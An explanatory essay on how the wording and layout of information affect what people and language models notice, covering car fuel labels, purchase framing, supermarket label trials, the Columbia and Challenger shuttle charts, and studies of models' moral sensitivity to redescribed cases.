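The analysis of the first experiment included 320 people, divided into four groups. Everyone saw the cars' prices. One group also saw annual fuel costs, another saw a greenhouse gas rating from 1 to 10, a third saw both, and the fourth saw fuel costs and gallons per 100 miles. After choosing, people rated from 1 to 5 how much they had considered the environment and the cost, and filled in a standard questionnaire about their environmental values.

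People who saw the greenhouse rating reported giving more thought to the environment (2.95 vs. 1.81) and less to cost (3.78 vs. 4.20) than people who didn't see it. Among those who saw it, people with strong environmental values were more likely to choose the efficient car, whereas values made no visible difference to the choices of those who didn't.

The link between people's values and their choices is better evidence than their reports of what they paid attention to. Seeing the word "greenhouse" on the screen in nine pairs of ratings may be enough to make someone say she considered the environment, but it would not explain why her choices followed her values.

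#### Did the rating tell people something new?

People might have responded to the rating because they hadn't known that cars with high fuel costs also emit more. Ungemach and colleagues tested this with 761 people, who each chose once between cars A and B. Everyone saw the cars' prices and fuel costs, plus either gallons per 100 miles or the greenhouse rating. Before choosing, half answered questions about how fuel costs and greenhouse ratings are related. The other half answered them after choosing.

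People who had chosen with the rating on the screen did not know more about the relationship afterwards, as they should have if the rating had taught them about it. In every group, the average estimate of the relationship's strength was between 6.2 and 6.6 out of 10. How strongly people thought the two were related did not predict which car they chose. Yet people were again more likely to choose the efficient car when they saw the rating, especially if they had strong environmental values.

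#### Removing the effect

The third experiment tested whether two measures could make the greenhouse rating unnecessary. Each of 606 people saw the prices and only one other attribute, either the fuel cost or the greenhouse rating. Half filled in the values questionnaire before choosing instead of afterwards. Half watched a short animation explaining that higher fuel costs go with higher emissions, and had to answer a question about it correctly. The table gives the results for each combination.

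| Before choosing | Choices followed values with fuel cost shown | Choices followed values with rating shown |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | Yes |
| Values questionnaire | Yes | Yes |
| Animation | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

After either preparation, people who saw only fuel costs also chose in line with their values, so the rating no longer had an advantage. The preparations made no detectable difference among people who saw the rating. Scores on the values questionnaire were about the same whether people filled it in before or after choosing, and whichever attribute they saw, so the rating does not seem to have created new values.

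These results are good evidence that people overlooked one of their own aims when they saw only fuel costs, because the researchers measured the aim separately from the choice and people acted on it once reminded of it. Comparing choices alone could not have shown this. The evidence about attention is still indirect, although Mertens, Hahnel and Brosch later recorded attention during choices of this kind.

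#### How equivalent were the labels?

A greenhouse rating follows from a fuel cost only with background knowledge, so this is a grade (b) pair. Most participants had at least part of that knowledge. In the third experiment, 78% of those who had not seen the animation correctly picked the car with the lowest emissions out of four described only by their fuel costs. A quarter of guesses would be right, so perhaps 71% knew the answer. The rating also shows how a car compares with all other new cars, which nobody can work out from two fuel costs. Most participants could therefore tell from either label which car was cleaner, but they may have learned something new from the rating about how clean it was.

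The animation raised the share of correct answers only from 78% to 85%, which seems too small a gain in knowledge to remove the effect. It also drew attention to greenhouse gases just before people chose. Ungemach and colleagues treat the animation as teaching people which car is better for the environment, and the questionnaire as reminding them of their values. A simpler explanation is that most people already knew that burning less fuel is better for the environment, and both the animation and the questionnaire reminded them that they cared.

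One result from the second experiment fits this explanation less well. Half of the participants had matched fuel costs to greenhouse ratings immediately before choosing, which should also have reminded them of emissions. They still responded to the rating on the choice screen about as much as the other half did. A brief mention of emissions may be a weaker reminder than fifteen questions about one's values or an animated lesson.

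Ungemach and colleagues also report, in less detail, that people's choices followed their environmental values much more closely when the technical efficiency figures for air conditioners were relabelled as an "Environmental Rating", without changing the numbers. This is again grade (b) at best, because a buyer who has never heard of a "Seasonal Energy Efficiency Rating" learns something from the new name.

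### Causes and purchases that the page leaves out

People can also overlook things that a page covers only in general terms. Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012, first published in 1978) studied a tree of reasons why a car might not start. Some garage mechanics imagined 100 such cases and divided them among seven main branches, including the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". Others did the same without three of the branches.

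If the missing branches account for 40 of the 100 cases, the mechanics with the shorter tree should add 40 cases to "all other problems". But people who see a shorter tree add too few, and wrongly assign the rest to the branches they can see.

The equivalence here is weaker than in the car choices. Both trees cover every possible cause, but the shorter one doesn't name some of them. An experienced mechanic could fill these in from memory, which would make the two trees a grade (b) pair for that reader. But for a reader who knows little about cars, the shorter tree contains less information.

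Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the underestimate. People may not think of the missing causes. They may think of a cause but be unsure where it belongs, and so count a flat battery under the ignition system. Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included all the important causes. Only the first explanation is a failure to notice. The third resembles the delivery manager's guess that a table was sorted by district because somebody suspects a problem there.

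#### What else the money could buy

Opportunity costs are what a person gives up by choosing something else. In *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009) tested whether shoppers think of them. Most of their experiments compared a plain description of a purchase with one that mentioned the money left over.

| Choice | Wording that mentioned the money | Share choosing | Plain wording | With mention |
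|---|---|---|---|---|
| A DVD for $14.99, or nothing | "Keep the $14.99 for other purchases" | To buy the DVD | 75% | 55% |
| An iPod for $399 or $299 | "leaving you $100 in cash" | The cheaper iPod, among buyers | 37% | 73% |
| A mug for $10 or $3.99, with real money | An extra $6.01 to spend on something else | The cheaper mug | 40% | 60% |
| A stereo for $1,000 or $700 | "leaving you $300" | The cheaper stereo | 59% | 82% |

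These are grade (a) pairs because the second wording adds only a subtraction or a statement of what not buying means. The result for real mugs was borderline statistically significant, but in the same direction as the others.

A price difference might influence people more when it is stated as a separate amount. To test this, Frederick and colleagues gave a third group the stereo choice with the words "Spend $300 more" beside the expensive model. In that group, 51% chose the cheaper stereo, about the same as with the plain wording. So more people chose the cheaper stereo only when the wording presented the $300 as money they would still have.

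To test more directly what students noticed, the researchers also asked some of them to list the advantages and disadvantages of each stereo before choosing. Of those who saw "leaving you $300 in cash", 30% mentioned other things they could buy, compared with 13% of those who didn't see the phrase. Students in both groups listed about four thoughts each, so the wording changed what they thought about without making them think more. Writing the list did not remove the effect of the wording, much as asking Bond and colleagues' students to review their objectives did little to help them.

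Still, 70% of students who read about the leftover cash mentioned no other purchase, and the link between mentioning another purchase and choosing the cheaper stereo was of borderline statistical significance. Some of the effect may therefore come from something else, such as a vague sense that the cheaper option now included a bonus.

Frederick and colleagues also checked whether shoppers took the extra words as advice to be frugal. They found no sign of this when they asked people how important frugality was and how guilty they would feel about the expensive option. In another experiment, they had students list things they would like to buy for about $20, supposedly for a separate study. These students were then more likely to choose the cheaper of two phones (47%, compared with 30%), although everyone saw the same description of the phones.

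People who already think about other uses for their money should respond less to such reminders, but the evidence for this is mixed. Among people who said they found it easy to spend money, mentioning the leftover cash raised the cheaper stereo's share from 41% to 87%. Among those who found spending painful, the share rose from 65% to 80%, which was not statistically significant, and the difference between the two groups was only marginally significant. Plantinga (2015) reports five experiments in which reminders influenced poor people as much as rich people, although poor people might be expected to keep opportunity costs in mind already.

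### Double counting and steering

Adding more translated attributes to a label can change people's choices. A car that uses less fuel has a lower fuel cost, needs fewer gallons per 100 miles and gets a better greenhouse rating, so a label with all three measures seems to give a buyer three reasons to choose it. In Ungemach and colleagues' first experiment, people chose the efficient car more often when they saw two measures of fuel use instead of one, whichever second measure they saw.

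Counting advantages can't explain the whole effect of the greenhouse rating. In the second and third experiments, everyone saw the same number of attributes, and the rating still made a difference. People who only counted advantages would also have favoured the efficient car regardless of their environmental values.

Buyers might instead take the rating as a hint that the government wants them to buy cleaner cars. Ungemach and colleagues reply that gallons per 100 miles would give a similar hint, which is not very convincing because gallons don't bring the environment to mind in the same way. More convincingly, they add that a hint alone would not explain why the response depended on people's values, though people who care about the environment may also be more willing to follow such a hint. They suggest telling participants that the attributes were drawn at random from a large pool, which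 would make the attributes useless as a hint.

One objection is that whoever picks the unit steers the choice. Ungemach and colleagues reply that a signpost helps people do what they already want, whereas double counting is closer to a trick. But most buyers want several things, and the rating that drew people's attention to the environment also drew it away from cost. Somebody who chose car B as a result would pay $1,425 more. Leaving the rating out isn't neutral either, since people with strong environmental values then chose as if they didn't have them.

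Ungemach and colleagues recommend that a label use the smallest set of units that covers its users' main aims. The designer would still have to find out what those aims are. Bond and colleagues' results suggest that asking each buyer an open question would miss about half of that buyer's aims, and that combining many people's answers into one list would work better.

Choosing an example of what money could buy gives even more room to influence people's decisions. Frederick and colleagues describe an apparently antiwar website that expressed the cost of the Iraq war, then estimated at $300 billion, as nine Twinkies a day for every American for a year. They point out that making the sacrifice seem so trivial could make the war more popular. President Eisenhower made a similar comparison in 1953, equating the cost of one heavy bomber with modern schools in more than 30 cities. In the stereo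 experiments, mentioning the leftover $300 was much less effective when the researchers suggested spending it on a weekend in Des Moines, Iowa.

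## Field trials of labels, and the charts and slides before two shuttle accidents

The people who chose between cars in Ungemach and colleagues' experiments didn't have to buy one. A real buyer also cares about the dealer's discount and whether the pushchair fits in the boot, and she may see a fuel figure weeks before she pays. Field trials test whether restating a fact still changes choices under these conditions.

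### Fuel costs for people buying a car

In *Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?*, Allcott and Knittel (2017) report two experiments with Americans shopping for a car. In one, staff with tablet computers approached customers at seven Ford dealerships. For the other, the researchers recruited people online who planned to buy within six months. Participants named the cars they were considering. The treatment groups then saw what each car would cost them in fuel, per year and over the time they expected to own it, based on their own mileage and the petrol price they expected. They also saw these sums compared with other purchases, so that a saving of $8,689 became "8.7 tickets to Hawaii". Dealership customers also saw an explanation of the miles-per-gallon illusion.

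New cars in America already carry a fuel economy label in the window. A buyer could work out the costs from that label and figures she had supplied, so the two forms are close to grade (a). Few buyers seem to have done this. Before seeing the costs, only 47% of people at the dealerships and 33% of those online correctly reported which of their top two cars used less fuel. Most of the others gave the same fuel cost for both.

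Months later, the researchers asked what people had bought.

| | Dealerships | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers analysed | 375 | 1,489 |
| Effect on fuel use of the car bought, in gallons per 100 miles (standard error) | +0.11 (0.11) | +0.03 (0.04) |
| Largest reduction within the 90% interval | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Largest gain within the 90% interval, in miles per gallon | 1.08 | 0.29 |
| The same, weighted to resemble all new-car buyers | 3.14 | 0.62 |

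The cars used a little over 4 gallons per 100 miles on average, so these effects are tiny. They are also in the direction of cars that use more fuel, though chance could easily have produced them. The online result rules out all but a very small average improvement in fuel economy. The dealership result is much less precise once the sample is weighted to resemble the country's car buyers.

The online experiment suggests where the effect was lost. Straight after seeing the costs, people leaned slightly more towards the more efficient of their two cars, a shift about equal to moving from 25 to 25.2 miles per gallon. But they also rated fuel economy 0.56 points less important on a ten-point scale than the control group did, and would pay $238 less for an extra 15 miles per gallon. Allcott and Knittel doubt that this was because people had previously overestimated the savings, since the control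 group would pay only $1,186 on average for an improvement that would save $583 a year. The figures seem to have helped people notice which car was cheaper to run, but also to have made them give running costs less weight. By the follow-up survey, four to 18 months later, their ratings of fuel economy and the sums they would pay for it no longer differed detectably from the control group's.

Some online participants also saw the cost of the climate damage each car would do, which resembles the greenhouse rating in the laboratory. One of these groups later bought cars that used significantly more fuel than the control group's. The four versions of the treatment did not differ significantly from one another, so this result may be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that a climate figure leads the average buyer to a cleaner car.

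Buyers may choose better even if the average does not change, because some may learn that an efficient car would save them more than they thought and others that it would save them less. The main laboratory finding was that a greenhouse rating made people's choices follow their values more closely, but Allcott and Knittel did not include environmental values in their analysis.

The trial also had practical weaknesses. Only 22% of the dealership customers who completed the first survey answered the second. The online survey firm assigned people to groups partly by when they arrived, although the researchers had asked for random assignment. The researchers found no sign that either problem had distorted the results.

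### Stickers in French supermarkets

The French health authorities commissioned a larger trial of the four labels they were considering in 2016 for the front of food packets. *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial. Research assistants put 1.9 million stickers on 1,266 products in 40 supermarkets, ten stores for each label, and another 20 served as controls. The products were breads, pastries, canned meals and fresh prepared foods such as pizza. The analysis covered 1.67 million purchases that 171,827 loyalty-card holders made during the trial and in the same weeks of the previous year.

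Two of the labels summarise a product. Nutri-Score grades it from A to E on a coloured scale, and SENS gives it one of four coloured triangles with advice on how often to eat it. The other two show nutrients separately, Nutri-Couleurs with traffic-light colours and Nutri-Repère with blue bars.

All four draw on facts that are mostly on the back of the packet, but Nutri-Score is grade (b) at best. Its scoring system also uses the amount of fruit, vegetables and fibre, which the packet doesn't have to state. The summary also loses information, since nobody can work out from a grade of C how much salt is in a pizza.

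The researchers scored the labelled food in each customer's basket from −15 (best) to 40 (worst), so a negative change is an improvement. The average score was about 5.6. They also interviewed shoppers in some of the stores. The last column gives the results of Crosetto and colleagues' laboratory study of the same labels.

| Label | Noticed the labels | Ranked three foods correctly, before and during the trial | Change in basket score in stores (standard error) | Change in the laboratory |
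|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | 48% | 56%, 89% | −0.142 (0.086) | −2.65 |
| Nutri-Couleurs | 31% | 61%, 28% | −0.115 (0.102) | −1.40 |
| SENS | 46% | 65%, 79% | −0.062 (0.070) | −0.81 |
| Nutri-Repère | 37% | 61%, 21% | −0.024 (0.077) | −1.02 |

Nutri-Score had the largest effect, but its standard error implies a 95% interval from about −0.31 to 0.03, which includes zero. The label increased purchases of the healthiest third of products in each category by about 14%, and had no detectable effect on purchases of the least healthy third. Most of the improvement came from fresh prepared foods, where products differ most in quality, so shoppers have the most to gain by switching.

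Shoppers can evidently read a label easily without changing what they buy by much. In the interviews, 89% of shoppers shown Nutri-Score could put three foods in the right order, yet the average basket hardly changed. Shoppers did much worse at this task with Nutri-Couleurs than with the nutrition table on the back of the packet, but Nutri-Couleurs came second for its effect on purchases, although the differences between the labels' effects are mostly too small to trust.

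### Why effects shrink outside the laboratory

On average, the effects in the supermarkets were 17 times smaller than in the laboratory. Having to pay does not obviously explain the difference, because the laboratory shoppers also knew they would have to buy some of what they picked. They chose food for their households from a catalogue of 290 products, then unexpectedly had to choose again from the same catalogue with a label on every product.

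That design draws attention to the labels, since they are the only thing that has changed in the past few minutes. In the supermarkets, fewer than half of the shoppers noticed them. But even if Nutri-Score had no effect on the 52% who didn't notice it, its effect on the others would be −0.142 / 0.48, or about −0.30, which is only a ninth of the laboratory figure. So if the shoppers' answers to the interviewers are roughly accurate, most of the gap must have arisen after people noticed the label.

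Dubois and colleagues suggest several other causes. Shoppers may return to their usual purchases once the novelty wears off, and the supermarket analysis left out the first four weeks. People in the laboratory knew researchers were watching, which can make them choose healthier food. Manufacturers could refuse the stickers, so many products on the shelves had none. Price and taste presumably matter too, since a shopper who knows one pizza is healthier may still prefer the cheaper one or the one her children will eat.

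For cars, the delay between seeing a label and buying is probably more important. Allcott and Knittel cite an experiment by Lucas Davis and Gilbert Metcalf in which showing people their personal energy costs significantly changed the hypothetical choices they made immediately afterwards. The buyers in Allcott and Knittel's own study had months to forget the information before buying a car.

Publication bias may widen the gap further, because researchers can easily abandon a small laboratory study that finds nothing. The researchers in both of these field trials registered them publicly and reported the disappointing results. A similar gap appears outside French food labels. Dubois and colleagues mention a meta-analysis in which calorie counts on menus reduced meals by 18 calories in laboratory and online studies and by a statistically insignificant 8 in restaurants.

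The size of the gap matters for policy. Other researchers used the laboratory results to estimate that Nutri-Score could prevent about 7,680 deaths a year from diet-related disease in France. Dubois and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with their much smaller figures, though they add that even small improvements in diet can affect health.

*Consumer study on the effects of the presence and location* (van den Akker and Elsen, 2023) tested the European Union's energy label on 4,897 people in Britain, Italy, Sweden and Poland. Participants chose between three fridge-freezers in a simulated online shop. Half saw an arrow with the energy class beside each model, and the others had to click through to the product pages to find out about energy use. With the arrows, 50% chose the most efficient model, compared with 33% without them, a difference of 17 points, give or take about 3.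 Without the arrows, people divided almost equally between the three models, as if efficiency made no difference to them.

Both groups could find the same facts, so this is a clear case of a little extra search effort changing a choice. In a separate task, moving the label around the shop's pages made no difference. But nobody bought a fridge, and the basket contained only three products, so the effect on real sales could be far smaller. *Nutrition info and other front-of-package labels and simulated food and beverage purchases* (Grummon, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), a more recent trial, also used simulated purchases. It compared six food-labelling systems among 5,636 American adults in a simulated online grocery. Labels that rated products from least to most healthy led to healthier choices than labels that marked only the healthy ones.

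### Columbia: a warning in the last line

The people responsible for a space shuttle have far more reason to read carefully than shoppers looking at a pizza label, but critics have blamed both fatal shuttle accidents partly on the layout of slides and charts.

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. While the crew were in orbit, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team tried to estimate the damage. One of their slides, from Boeing, compared the strike with earlier tests in which foam had hit the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Its title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", meant that the software for predicting damage had tended to overestimate it. The last line, a bullet at the lowest level, gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests.

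The foam that struck Columbia was 640 times as large as the test pieces, so the tests were a very poor guide to the damage it could do. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

This is a case of buried information. The engineers could have put the difference in size in the title and the software's record in the last line without adding or removing a fact, so this would have been a grade (a) change. In a passage that Tufte quotes in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board* (2003), the official inquiry found that the headings, arrangement and bullet sizes "served to highlight what management already believed". The engineers had reported their analysis as incomplete and uncertain, but the manager who received it thought it was rigorous. The inquiry's account doesn't establish whether he missed the last line or read it and gave it little weight.

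He then condensed the presentation into an informal spoken briefing that omitted the uncertainties, so the team in charge of the mission faced missing information as well as information that was hard to notice. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes this as a general pattern at NASA, where reports became shorter and simpler as they moved up the hierarchy, and weak signals of danger sometimes disappeared.

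Edward Tufte, a statistician who writes about chart design, blames Microsoft PowerPoint, whose bulleted outlines he considers unfit for serious analysis. Several readers of his website disagreed. Karl Keller, a communications consultant, replied that drawing comfort from tests on such small pieces would be just as illogical in an ordinary document. David Glover, an advertising writer, drafted a replacement that also used bullets. He wrote that the tests had used small pieces, that the real piece was much larger, and that nobody knew how much damage it could do.

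Another reader asked for independent evidence comparing PowerPoint with other methods. Tufte pointed to his own study of several thousand slides and called the inquiry's experience "a fairly clean test". It was hardly a clean test, because nobody gave similar managers the same facts in another form. Glover's version does suggest that the slide's order and wording mattered more than its bullets.

### Challenger: temperatures the engineers did not have

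Seventeen years earlier, the shuttle Challenger had broken apart shortly after launch, also killing seven astronauts. Its booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber-like O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the manufacturer, feared that cold would stiffen the rings and let gas escape past them, a leak they called blow-by. The evening before the launch, with a forecast of 26 to 29°F (about −3 to −2°C), they recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C). Their managers agreed, but reversed the decision after NASA asked them to reconsider.

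In his book *Visual Explanations*, Tufte argues that the engineers had the right theory but failed to display it. None of their 13 charts plotted damage against temperature for all the earlier flights. The charts gave temperatures for only two of the 24 launches. The missing temperatures included those for 17 launches without erosion, which a reader needs for comparison. Tufte drew a scatterplot of all the flights, showing an index of seal damage against temperature. Damage rises as the temperature falls towards 53°F, and the forecast for Challenger lies far to the left of the earlier flights. With such a chart, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

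Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002) replied in a paper they wrote with Roger Boisjoly, one of the Morton Thiokol engineers. They mainly object that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's scatterplot. The engineers had calculated ring temperatures for only two earlier flights. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for the air temperatures at every launch, along with much other information, but received none of it. Air temperatures would not have been enough anyway, because a ring can be much colder than the air around it after several cold nights. Robison and his colleagues also say that the scatterplot mixes air temperatures with ring temperatures.

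They also say that Tufte measured the wrong thing. His index combines several kinds of damage, but the engineers were mainly worried about blow-by, and judged its severity from the soot it left.

| | January 1985 flight | October 1985 flight |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature at launch | 64°F | 78°F |
| Calculated ring temperature | 53°F | 75°F |
| Colour of the soot | Black | Light grey |
| Extent of the soot around a joint | 80° and 110° on two joints | 30° to 40° |

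Tufte considered the October flight a devastating counterexample to the engineers' case, because it had blow-by on a warm day. The engineers counted it as evidence for their case, because it had much less blow-by than the colder flight. A bench test also supported their case. When they pulled apart two plates with a ring squeezed between them, the ring kept contact at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and lost it for more than ten minutes at 50°F. But the rings had held in full-scale rockets fired on the ground at 47 to 50°F. The engineers knew their evidence didn't prove that cold was the cause. They argued that a launch at 29°F would be far outside their experience, and that this was reason enough to wait.

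If this account is right, Challenger is mainly a case of missing information. A chart of blow-by against ring temperature would have had only two points, and rearranging them could not have produced Tufte's curve. The account comes partly from one of the people Tufte criticised, but it is specific about what the engineers asked for and when.

Part of Tufte's argument still holds. Robison and colleagues say that calculating the ring temperature for every flight would not have been worth the time "when the variable was not thought relevant". But Boisjoly had suspected since January 1985 that cold was a factor. Nobody had sorted the flights by temperature, just as the delivery manager had not sorted her orders by district. Sorting the flights might have shown why the missing figures were worth pursuing. Robison and colleagues accept that the presentation could have been better.

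### Judging a chart after a disaster

Both cases are easier to interpret in hindsight. We notice the important line of the Columbia slide because we know which one it was. Plotting damage against temperature likewise means assuming that temperature is the right variable. In 1985 the engineers also suspected other causes, including the putty that protected the joints and a high-pressure leak test that could push a ring out of place. Someone who plotted damage against each of these would not have known which graph showed the real cause.

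Each case also has only one outcome, and inquiries don't usually examine the slides from flights that landed safely. We therefore can't tell how often a badly arranged slide does no harm, or how often a good one fails to prevent an accident. Even if readers had taken the last line of the Columbia slide seriously, the crew might still have died, because the slide was about tiles and the fatal hole was in a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing.

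People can also notice a danger and still fail to act on it. NASA's managers heard the Morton Thiokol engineers recommend against launching, and had known since the previous August that the seals were dangerous. Tufte accepts that the managers were under pressure to launch but thinks that clear evidence would have overcome it. Robison and colleagues think that NASA had in effect begun to demand proof that the flight would fail, which neither two data points nor even 24 could have provided. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same reversal of the burden of proof in 2003. Managers had turned down the Debris Assessment Team's request for photographs of the wing in orbit, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it.

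## Tests of language models: finding what matters morally in redescribed cases

In these tests, a language model is given a written description of a case and answers a question about it. The description is its only information about the case, so it depends entirely on which details the writer included and how the writer worded them.

### How a written dilemma points to its own moral content

Most published dilemmas make their moral features easy to find. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, call this pre-highlighting and list five editorial moves that produce it. Here is an invented case before anyone has edited it:

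> On Thursday evening Dora went through the rowing club's receipts at her kitchen table, with the radio on. Paul, the treasurer, had claimed £60 for petrol in the second week of May. The new oars had arrived, painted bright green. Paul's van spent the second week of May at the garage, waiting for a gearbox. He has coached the under-twelves for eleven years.

Someone preparing it for a test might write this instead:

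> Dora discovers that Paul, the treasurer of her rowing club, has stolen £60 by making a false claim for petrol. He has given the club eleven years of loyal service. Should she report him or stay silent?

| Editorial move | What it does to Dora's case |
|---|---|
| Keep only details that obviously matter morally | The claim and the eleven years stay, while the kitchen table and the radio go |
| Use words that carry a judgement | "Stolen", "false" and "loyal" |
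| Present the case as an explicit dilemma | The last sentence offers two options |
| Leave out striking but irrelevant details | The bright green oars go |
| Rely on readers to assume that whatever remains is relevant | Every remaining fact becomes a clue |

A reader of the first version has to connect the date of the claim with the van's week at the garage. The second version states that connection. It also rules out the possibility, left open by the receipts, that Paul had borrowed a car. The two versions are therefore not equivalent at any grade, and a model that does better on the second had less to judge and didn't have to search for the connection.

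### Models and lay people on tidy and untidy cases

Kilov and his colleagues first used 12 vignettes from published collections. One was the well-known story of Heinz, who can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife. For each vignette, they asked six models to list up to five morally relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each mattered, recommend an action, and name any further information that would help. These questions separate noticing a feature from weighing it, which few other tests of models do.

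Lay people answered the same questions, and the researchers picked the best lay answer for each case. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers without being told which came from models. The researchers used these comparisons to estimate the odds that each model's answer would beat the lay one. The table converts the odds for the first question, about finding the relevant features, into percentages.

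| Model | Wins against the lay answer, published vignettes | Wins against the lay answer, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The last column comes from a second experiment with 12 unpublished cases, which the researchers had GPT-4o edit to remove morally loaded words. The cases mix relevant facts with irrelevant ones. In one, Julian's family is celebrating his grandmother's 80th birthday amid candles, polished silverware and raised glasses. She serves him grilled octopus, and a sentence in the middle mentions that he has just finished a book about how intelligent octopuses are. Three of the six models now did worse than lay people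 at finding the morally relevant facts, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing them. No model differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

No case appeared in both forms, so this is not an invariance test. Some of the published vignettes were probably in the models' training data, and the second experiment also used different lay answers and judges. Most of the new cases still ended by asking what the character should do, so the editing undid only some of the five moves. The models' lead evidently disappeared on unfamiliar and less tidy cases, but we can't tell how much of the change came from removing the highlighting.

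The measure also has limits. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people on any of the questions, perhaps because the judges, who were lay people too, couldn't recognise a more expert answer. Kilov and colleagues also acknowledge that differences in style between people's and models' answers may have influenced the judges.

### A thousand cases with added noise

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) later reached a more optimistic conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They introduced MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 cases written by GPT-5.4, and tested eight models released between February and April 2026: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B.

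Each model listed the morally relevant features of every case in its clean form and with five kinds of noise. Three kinds put a story before the case (one unpleasant, one neutral and one pleasant), one put an unrelated conversation before it, and one added irrelevant details to the case itself. If the noise is irrelevant, a model that picks out the right features should list the same ones each time. The researchers could therefore compare each model's lists for the same case, without paying people or relying on another model to judge the answers.

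To compare two lists of features, they used a program that converts each feature's text into 4,096 numbers, the coordinates of an arrow. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The score for two features is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each feature in one list gets the score of its closest match in the other, and the similarity of the lists is the average of these scores.

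```
cosine(u, v)  =  (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

similarity    =  average, over features f in list 1, of the
                 highest cosine(f, g) for any feature g in list 2
```

Even lists for unrelated cases are somewhat similar, since most will mention a duty or a harm. To set a baseline, the researchers compared 500 pairs of lists for unrelated cases for each model. The baselines ranged from 0.57 to 0.69, while the models' average similarity between clean and noisy versions ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a much smaller and older model, scored close to the baseline or below it in several conditions, so the measure can detect large failures.

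In 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise, the noise did significantly change how many features the model listed. Kilov and colleagues think the models mostly divided the same content into more or fewer items, but accept that their measure may be too coarse to show a real change.

A worked example suggests that the average match could fail to reveal an important omission. In one of the test cases, Anika Patel wants to pay an agency to care for older relatives because the family's tradition leaves the same women with the unpaid work. Suppose a model lists ten features for the clean version, and each has a match of 0.87 in the noisy list. Now suppose the noisy list leaves out the burden on the women, which may be the most important consideration in the case, and the closest remaining item matches it at only 0.60. The average falls from 0.870 to 0.843, which is still far above any floor.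 The drop is also within the normal spread between cases, which had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.05.

If the noise is truly irrelevant, stability is necessary for finding the right features, but not sufficient. A model that overlooked the women's unpaid work in both versions would score perfectly for stability. The researchers warn that a model could also score well by giving generic answers. The gap between the scores and the floors makes this less likely, because a model that gave the same list for every case would have a floor as high as its score.

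### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The newer models may be better at this task, but nobody has reported testing them on the 12 untidy cases from 2025, or testing the older models on MORPH-1K, so we don't know whether models have improved.

The cases also differ in a way that could explain the results even if the models had not improved. The instructions for adding irrelevant details to MORPH-1K forbade any change to the existing wording, so the loaded words stayed. The noisy version of Anika's case adds a ticking clock, creaking chairs and a spoon tapping a glass, but it still ends with the question of whether respecting the family's structure is "an obligation in itself" or whether "loyalty sometimes means revising inherited roles". A model can find two of the main considerations in that sentence alone. The researchers had also favoured cases with high scores for moral vocabulary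 when choosing the final 1,000. The later study therefore tested whether irrelevant details hide features that the text already highlights, whereas the earlier one removed some of the highlighting.

Finally, the studies measure different things, so both results could be right. A model can list the same features every time and still find fewer than a person would. The most useful next test would be to remove the loaded words from the MORPH-1K cases and have people check which features the models no longer find.

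In both studies, the prompt told the models that the text had morally relevant features. Neither study shows whether a model would mention those features if asked only to check Dora's arithmetic, for example.

### Changing the narrator, the labels and the order of the answer

Other studies record the models' verdicts but not which features the models found. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged the posts by blaming the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or by asking for more information. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote the posts. Some rewrites made small surface edits, such as changing the weather or removing an unimportant sentence, and others changed the point of view.

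| Model | Changed verdicts, surface edits | Changed verdicts, point of view | Posts on which three runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| Average | 7.5% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

The last column shows how often a model's verdicts differed when it judged the same unedited post three times. The researchers conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond this ordinary variation. But this column isn't quite comparable with the flip rates. When three runs disagree, usually only one differs from the other two, so an average of 8.3% implies that a single run departs from the majority only about 3% of the time. A flip rate of 7.5% may therefore include a small real effect. The 24.3% for point of view is well above both 8.3% and 3%.

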